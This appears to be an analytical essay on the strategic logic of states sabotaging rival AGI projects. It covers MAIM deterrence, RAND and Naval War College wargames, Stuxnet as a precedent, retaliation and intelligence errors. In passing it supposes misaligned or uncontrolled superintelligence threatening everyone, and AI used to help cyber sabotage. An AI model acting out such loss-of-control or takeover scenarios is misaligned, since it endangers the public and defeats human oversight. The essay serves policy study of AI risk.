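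It is also uncertain whether shared danger discourages sabotage. It favors cooperation in the example only because sabotage is assumed to make both sides less safe. If sabotage instead delays a reckless project, it may make a catastrophe less likely, which gives a state that fears catastrophe a reason to attack. Some governments in Intelligence Rising reasoned this way about companies that ignored safety. In its model of agreements to slow down, RAND found that a state is partly deterred from cheating if it expects to share in a catastrophe it risks causing. Deterring a state that cheats only to get ahead requires a way to detect the cheating.

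Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both states. This is nearly the opposite of Root's simplest result, but their states choose whether to hold back their own AI development, while Root's choose whether to sabotage each other's. Another RAND model also deals with a development choice, whether to speed up AGI. A state could reasonably slow its own project and still sabotage a rival that refused to slow down.

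*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that the results of such models depend heavily on whose AI is dangerous. In its basic version, where only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, pausing is the sole equilibrium only if disaster is certain. If a loser's misaligned AI can also cause one, pausing is the sole equilibrium across the whole upper range of risk. Under the second assumption, a saboteur who delays the leader may not make anyone safe, because the projects behind it are also dangerous.

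### Whether leaders would believe in a decisive lead

RAND's conclusion about preventive attack depends most on what leaders believe about AGI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could make a preventive war less likely. They might still risk a nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were evidently improving themselves faster and faster in an intelligence explosion. Leaders could therefore become convinced late and suddenly, with little time to prepare anything except an attack.

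Clark concludes from this that informing leaders about how powerful AI may become, though normally a good thing, may also make them more likely to attack. But a leader could accept that AGI will be powerful and still doubt that it will give anyone lasting control. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. RAND distinguishes a temporary head start from a "decisive economic advantage", a dominance that lasts because it reinforces itself. In the missile example, only that lasting dominance would justify a strike.

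Root's basic result requires only that leaders value a lead enough to prefer sabotaging a cooperative rival over cooperating with it, even if they don't expect explosive growth or permanent domination. Many rivals may meet that condition even without AGI. But leaders who cared mainly about growth would not, nor would those who thought the rival could quickly catch up.

### What the attacker knows and what it can achieve

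A government may also be unsure how close its rival is. If it sees a 40% chance that the rival will soon gain a lead, and that lead would mean a loss of 100, its expected loss is 40, too low to justify cyber sabotage in the first example. But uncertainty can also make an attack more attractive. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in a 2014 article, cited by Burdette and Demelash, that a state may attack on ambiguous evidence if it fears that a rival could finish a weapons program unseen. An AI project that a rival can't inspect can cause the same fear.

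This problem still matters when applying Root's simplest game to a real race. The game's dominant choice is best even for a player who can't predict the rival's move, but the players know the payoffs. Real payoffs depend on each side's progress, which either government may misjudge.

Another objection is that sabotage may delay a rival only briefly. In the first example, cyber sabotage is worthwhile because it lowers the chance of a rival's lead by 10 percentage points. If it lowered that chance by only 4 points, it would prevent an expected loss of 4 (4% of 100), which is less than its cost of 5. In the prisoner's dilemma example, sabotaging a cooperative rival is worthwhile only if it cuts the rival's growth from 8% to below 4%. An attack that delayed a single training run by a few weeks might reduce growth by much less.

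Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and have had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents to help most with the shortage of experts, so past operations may understate what future sabotage could achieve. A government with advanced AI could then be tempted to use it to keep a rival from building its own, which fits RAND's finding about preserving a monopoly.

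*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative to MAIM that relies on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. As one form of resilience, Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers so that an attack would take more resources. This would help most clearly against missiles, since a cyberattack on software that all the sites share might still affect every one.

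The attacker may also expect retaliation. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested that cyberattacks on AGI projects "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, but it addressed his discussion of missile strikes, warning that both countries are nuclear powers. In RAND's framework, a leader who trusts Stokes's estimate will see sabotage as low-risk, while one who expects a cyberattack to end in strikes may decide it isn't worth the risk.

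In Root's simplest game, by contrast, a state that fears sabotage has a reason to commit it. Both states choose once, so neither can hold back in return for the other's restraint. A state that expects an attack whatever it does should attack too, since in the example it gets 1 by attacking and −2 by holding back. The threat of retaliation deters a state only if its rival would hold back when left alone and would have time to respond to an attack. Two governments with the same evidence about a rival's willingness to use cyberattacks could therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether to attack, depending on whether they think their own behavior will affect what the rival does.

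### Why crises over territory don't test this incentive

The older games tested little of this because their players mostly fought over territory or allies. In the International Crisis Wargame, Other State wanted the Gray Region, and most teams aimed to restore the old borders. Nobody told them that Other State would be permanently stronger a year later. A cyberattack could help a team win the war, but the scenario included no future loss of power for it to prevent.

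Players in these games also faced a rival that was already threatening or attacking someone. A preventive attack on an AI project could come in peacetime, against a rival that has done nothing but advance its AI. Without an invasion to justify the attack, officials might be more reluctant than players were in a war over the Gray Region. The AI setting may therefore weaken some reasons to attack as well as add a new one.

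The older games are still useful evidence of how players judge the cost of cyberattacks. American officials in the Naval War College games feared that launching one would cause escalation, and they might fear the same in an AI race. But someone who weighs costs against benefits could refuse to sabotage a rival to prevent a small loss and agree to do it to prevent a much larger one. The officials' restraint doesn't show whether they had a firm rule against starting a cyberattack or saw too little to gain from one.

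Some crises over territory involve a lasting change in power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Control of Taiwan could similarly decide who gets the most advanced chips, as players in Intelligence Rising recognized when they seized its factories. A wargame about Taiwan would come closer to testing the incentive for sabotage if players knew that losing the factories meant losing the race to AGI.

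Researchers could use the International Crisis Wargame to test whether expecting a rival to gain a decisive AI lead makes sabotage more attractive. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the teams that Other State will gain a lasting lead in AI within a year. All teams would face the same invasion and have the same option to sabotage Other State's AI laboratories. If the teams that expected to fall behind chose sabotage more often, the expected loss of power would explain the difference.

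## Whether a sabotaged state would hold back

A government whose AI project is sabotaged must decide whether to retaliate and whether to keep racing. It could choose not to retaliate and then rebuild faster than before. That would keep the peace, but the attack would only have delayed the project. Analysts who expect sabotage to stay well below war are predicting only that victims will not retaliate. The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also requires victims to slow down.

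### The case that restraint would hold

Jacob Stokes makes the case for restraint in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He assumes that AGI exists or is close, and asks what the United States and China would do at each stage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes one possibility, in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article about the report, Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation because governments already accept cyberattacks, to some extent, as normal behavior below the threshold of war. He treats missile strikes as the last and most dangerous option because they would cross a line that the United States and China have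 never crossed.

TechRadar's writer finds it reasonable to expect restraint, given how many cyberattacks China has launched on American infrastructure. The United States has not answered them with force. But most of the known intrusions stole information or gained access for later use, and left the victims' systems running. Destroying months of work on a national priority would be more serious.

Governments have also had little chance to show how they would respond to severe damage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that cyberattacks have at times done significant harm but have never broadly disabled an enemy's society, even in the war in Ukraine. It also describes cyber operations as the field where an AGI would most plausibly far outperform people. An attacker with advanced AI might therefore do more harm than any victim of a cyberattack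 has yet suffered.

Another reason for restraint is Stokes's argument that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes be unworkable. A victim who believed this could lose a training run without concluding that it had lost its place in the world. But a rival who believed it would have less reason to attack, so restraint is most likely where sabotage is already unlikely.

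Stokes describes his method as informed speculation and recommends an exercise in which American officials work out whether and how they would try to block a Chinese AGI project. The exercise would test his expectation about retaliation only if someone also played China after the attack.

### What Iran did after Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the closest historical parallel to sabotage of an AI project, because it was a covert cyberattack meant to delay a program the attackers feared. Journalists and security researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted it. The staff of Iran's enrichment plant apparently did not know for months why their centrifuges kept failing. Researchers identified the worm in 2010, and that November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

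Iran did not go to war over the attack, but it kept enriching uranium. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the damage became visible.

Iran also used cyberattacks. In August 2012, a virus wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. Between late 2011 and mid-2013, hackers repeatedly disrupted the websites of American banks. The US Justice Department later charged seven Iranians over those attacks, which hit 46 companies, and said the seven had worked for the Iranian government.

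It is uncertain whether the attacks on Aramco and the banks were retaliation for Stuxnet. The Aramco attack may instead have been a response to a destructive cyberattack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, and the bank attacks may have been a response to the Western sanctions that were then cutting Iran off from the financial system.

On any of these counts, Iran did not go to war over the sabotage, but it did not give up its enrichment program either. The case supports Stokes's expectation about large-scale retaliation, but it is poor evidence that sabotage persuades a government to abandon a project it considers vital. Sabotage also did not settle the dispute, since Israel and the United States, which had relied on it, bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025.

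Iran may also have held back because it was weak. It could not have won a war against the United States, while a sabotaged China or United States would face a rival of similar strength. Iran was not close to dominating its enemies, so a delay of some months did it little lasting harm. A state about to gain a decisive AI lead could lose much more from a delay of the same length.

### Calm times and crises

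Jason Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 2020 article that cyber conflict relieves pressure in relatively calm times, because governments can compete, punish and send warnings without using soldiers. In a serious crisis, they argued, the same capabilities add to the pressure. Cyberattacks work best as a surprise, so each side has a reason to move early. An intrusion that officials would normally dismiss as spying may also look like preparation for war.

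*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some characteristics of cyber conflict that suggest a sabotaged state might hold back, and others that suggest it might not. Cyber conflicts have spread to more targets and become more severe, but have not yet escalated beyond cyberspace. However, cyberattacks are hard to warn of, governments struggle to signal what they intend by them, and the attacks are likely to be first-strike weapons.

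Most recorded cases of restraint after a cyberattack, including Iran's response to Stuxnet, come from periods without an acute military crisis. A government that expected an AI race to end soon could behave as it would in a crisis, even if no troops were moving and the situation looked calm from outside. If its project were sabotaged, it would want to know what its rival meant to do next. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players feared that a cyberattack was the start of a Chinese campaign, and this fear made them more aggressive.

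Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a victim may see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended. A data center that trains a new model might also run software for the armed forces, and the victim could not tell from the damage alone which the attacker wanted to stop. Washington and Beijing began work on a channel for talks about AI after their leaders met in May 2026, according to CNAS. A victim could use such a channel to demand an explanation before responding, though it might not believe the answer.

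A government near a decisive lead also has less time to spare. Suppose a state is six months ahead of its rival and each successful attack sets it back two months. After one attack it is still four months ahead, and after three its lead is gone. Its reason to retaliate depends on both the damage so far and how many more attacks it expects. A state five years ahead could ignore the same three attacks.

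High stakes could also encourage restraint. A war would put the leader's data centers at risk. If the leader needs only a few more months to finish its AI project, its best response may be to repair the damage, improve its security and say nothing. It could punish the attacker later from a much stronger position. A rival that saw no retaliation might wrongly conclude that the sabotage had worked.

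### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state will act to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The state will see its survival at risk whether the rival controls the AI and uses it to dominate everyone else, or loses control and the AI itself threatens everyone. They compare the result with nuclear deterrence, because "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly" when it expects to be stopped.

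MAIM deters a state from racing by threatening to make its AI project fail, which would waste its money and effort, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to destroy an attacker's cities after an attack. Sabotage is only one part of the broader plan, which also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the idea in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that states have both the motive and the means to sabotage AI projects. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centers so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground, and security at most laboratories is lax. They also expect governments to have little trouble justifying sabotage, at home and abroad, once a rival is close to having sole control of an army of machine geniuses. If they are right, a sabotaged state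 might find few allies willing to support retaliation.

Delaney assesses the theory by breaking it into three claims, each of which assumes the previous ones are true. He imagines the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, but the reasoning applies to other pairs. Russia has little hope of competing in AI, so it may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
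|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research | Even a superintelligence may struggle to disarm a nuclear power |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China will not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying |
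| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | It may think China is bluffing, or keep building despite the attacks |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will operate. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China succeeds in causing a long delay and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome would not necessarily mean war, since the United States could refuse by moving the work to better-protected sites. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show that the case for MAIM depends on assumptions about the victim as well as the attacker.

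A single cyberattack might not cause the delay of at least six months that the second claim requires. China could need a long series of cyberattacks, or physical attacks as well. The evidence that victims tolerate isolated cyberattacks would then be a poor guide to the third claim.

Delaney thinks the attacker's conduct would affect whether the victim gives way. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, it would probably provoke escalation. If China offered to limit its own AI in return, the United States would find a joint slowdown easier to accept, and its leaders could present it as a response to their own worries about safety. American hawks might still regard any such deal as submission.

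### No clear threshold and poor intelligence

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published a critique of MAIM in 2025. Mazarr restates and extends it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One of their objections is that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps. Delaney notes that the leader could exploit this by enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

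A defender of MAIM can reply that a threat may deter even without a precise limit. Delaney's example is a Russian jet approaching the territory of a NATO country. Nobody knows exactly what would make NATO shoot the jet down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

The comparison is weaker from the victim's side. A pilot who enters foreign airspace knows he has crossed a border, but a company that starts a slightly larger training run may not think it has done anything provocative. Its government would then see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack, which would make restraint harder. Agreed limits on training runs would therefore help prevent an attack and help keep the peace after one.

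Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that either side would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily a state could attack by mistake. Suppose that one suspicious project in ten is actually close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies judge each project correctly 80% of the time. Of 100 suspicious projects, they would on average flag 8 correctly and 18 wrongly. A government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

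Delaney expects China to follow American developments closely, because American companies are unlikely to have good enough security to stop it. But he thinks predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than observing its development. Better spying would improve the 80% figure in the example, but a government still would not know how much power the finished AI would bring.

How much these errors matter depends on the means of attack. A mistaken missile strike could start a war, while mistaken covert sabotage would waste the attacker's access and might delay the victim by a few weeks. The objection is therefore strongest against the upper rungs of the MAIM ladder, though it also matters for covert sabotage if the victim misreads it as preparation for something worse.

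### Too many targets and pressure to hurry

Mazarr also thinks the basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney answers that computing power is currently very centralized. Even if the United States could protect it, the time and money spent doing so might let China catch up.

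An attacker that has to disable every site is much less likely to succeed when there are more of them. If each attack independently has an 80% chance of success, the attacker has a 33% chance of disabling all of five sites but only about a 1% chance of disabling all of 20. This applies less to hidden interference with a training run, since the attacker needs to corrupt only that run. But the victim may lose less from a corrupted run than from having its buildings burned down.

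The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. That possibility would give leaders a reason to hurry or to hide their progress. He and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

A victim can speed up or hide its AI project without retaliating. A government could respond to a failed training run by moving its best researchers to a secret site and doubling its spending. Observers would see no escalation, even though the attack had made the race more dangerous. A wargame that recorded only retaliation would miss this response.

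Secrecy would be difficult if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that frontier data centers are too big and hot to bury easily. But Delaney mentions that the leader could continue under attack by using hardened underground sites or spreading training over many places. This disagreement is partly about engineering, and new training methods could change the answer. Delaney thinks reliable verification would reduce the pressure to race, since each state could check that the other was not racing secretly. Both states would want such checks if they accepted a slowdown, but the saboteur would also lose some secrecy if it had to let inspectors into its own laboratories.

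### Should AI projects be easy to sabotage?

The disagreement over MAIM leads to opposite advice about security. Delaney reasons that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centers built in remote places, away from military sites and cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also want American projects to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what the projects were doing and stop them with cyberattacks instead of missiles.

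Someone who prefers the race should want the reverse, including protected data centers and a public commitment to severe retaliation. They should also try to persuade China that the United States does not plan to crush it.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy combines parts of both positions. Like the supporters of racing, they want AI infrastructure that can withstand an attack, but their aim is to avoid disaster and leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible. A victim that had lost its only large training site might feel it had to strike back before it fell behind.

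Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, though he admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its society from AI-related dangers and its AI projects from attack. Protecting the projects would include hiding and dispersing parts of them, which could make the promises less reassuring because a rival that can no longer find a laboratory may suspect the worst about it.

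Mazarr also wants any attacker to expect retaliation. In his account, the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side knew that the victim of a first strike could hit back. He thinks MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike the means of keeping order. Under his plan, the United States would keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to get away with attacking its AI. Stokes draws on the expectation that victims tend to hold back, which makes sabotage look usable to a laggard, while Mazarr wants laggards to expect the United States to retaliate.

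A government with a policy of guaranteed retaliation might feel bound to respond before it knew who was responsible. To make the threat safe, Mazarr would need the better attribution that he includes under intelligence.

These arguments rest on a disagreement about how suddenly AI will change the balance of power. The case for MAIM is strongest if one project could pull far ahead within months. Mazarr, like Frelinger, expects progress to be slow and uneven, so no single moment would give one state complete control. A sabotaged government that agreed with him would think it had time to recover and little reason to risk war. He also thinks neither government yet sees a decisive moment approaching. But he concedes that beliefs matter at least as much as reality, and that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change how states weigh the risks.

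People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM if they value the possible outcomes differently. Delaney compares a nuclear war, a peaceful joint slowdown and an unopposed American race. The slowdown would give researchers longer to solve alignment.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American official values a safe future shared with China at 80, a safe future dominated by the United States at 100, and a failure to solve alignment at 0. The official thinks researchers have a 70% chance of solving alignment after a slowdown and a 40% chance without one. The slowdown is then worth 56 and racing is worth 40. If a nuclear war also counts as 0, MAIM is the better policy as long as its chance of ending in one is below about 29%. If the official values a nuclear war at −100, the limit falls to about 10%.
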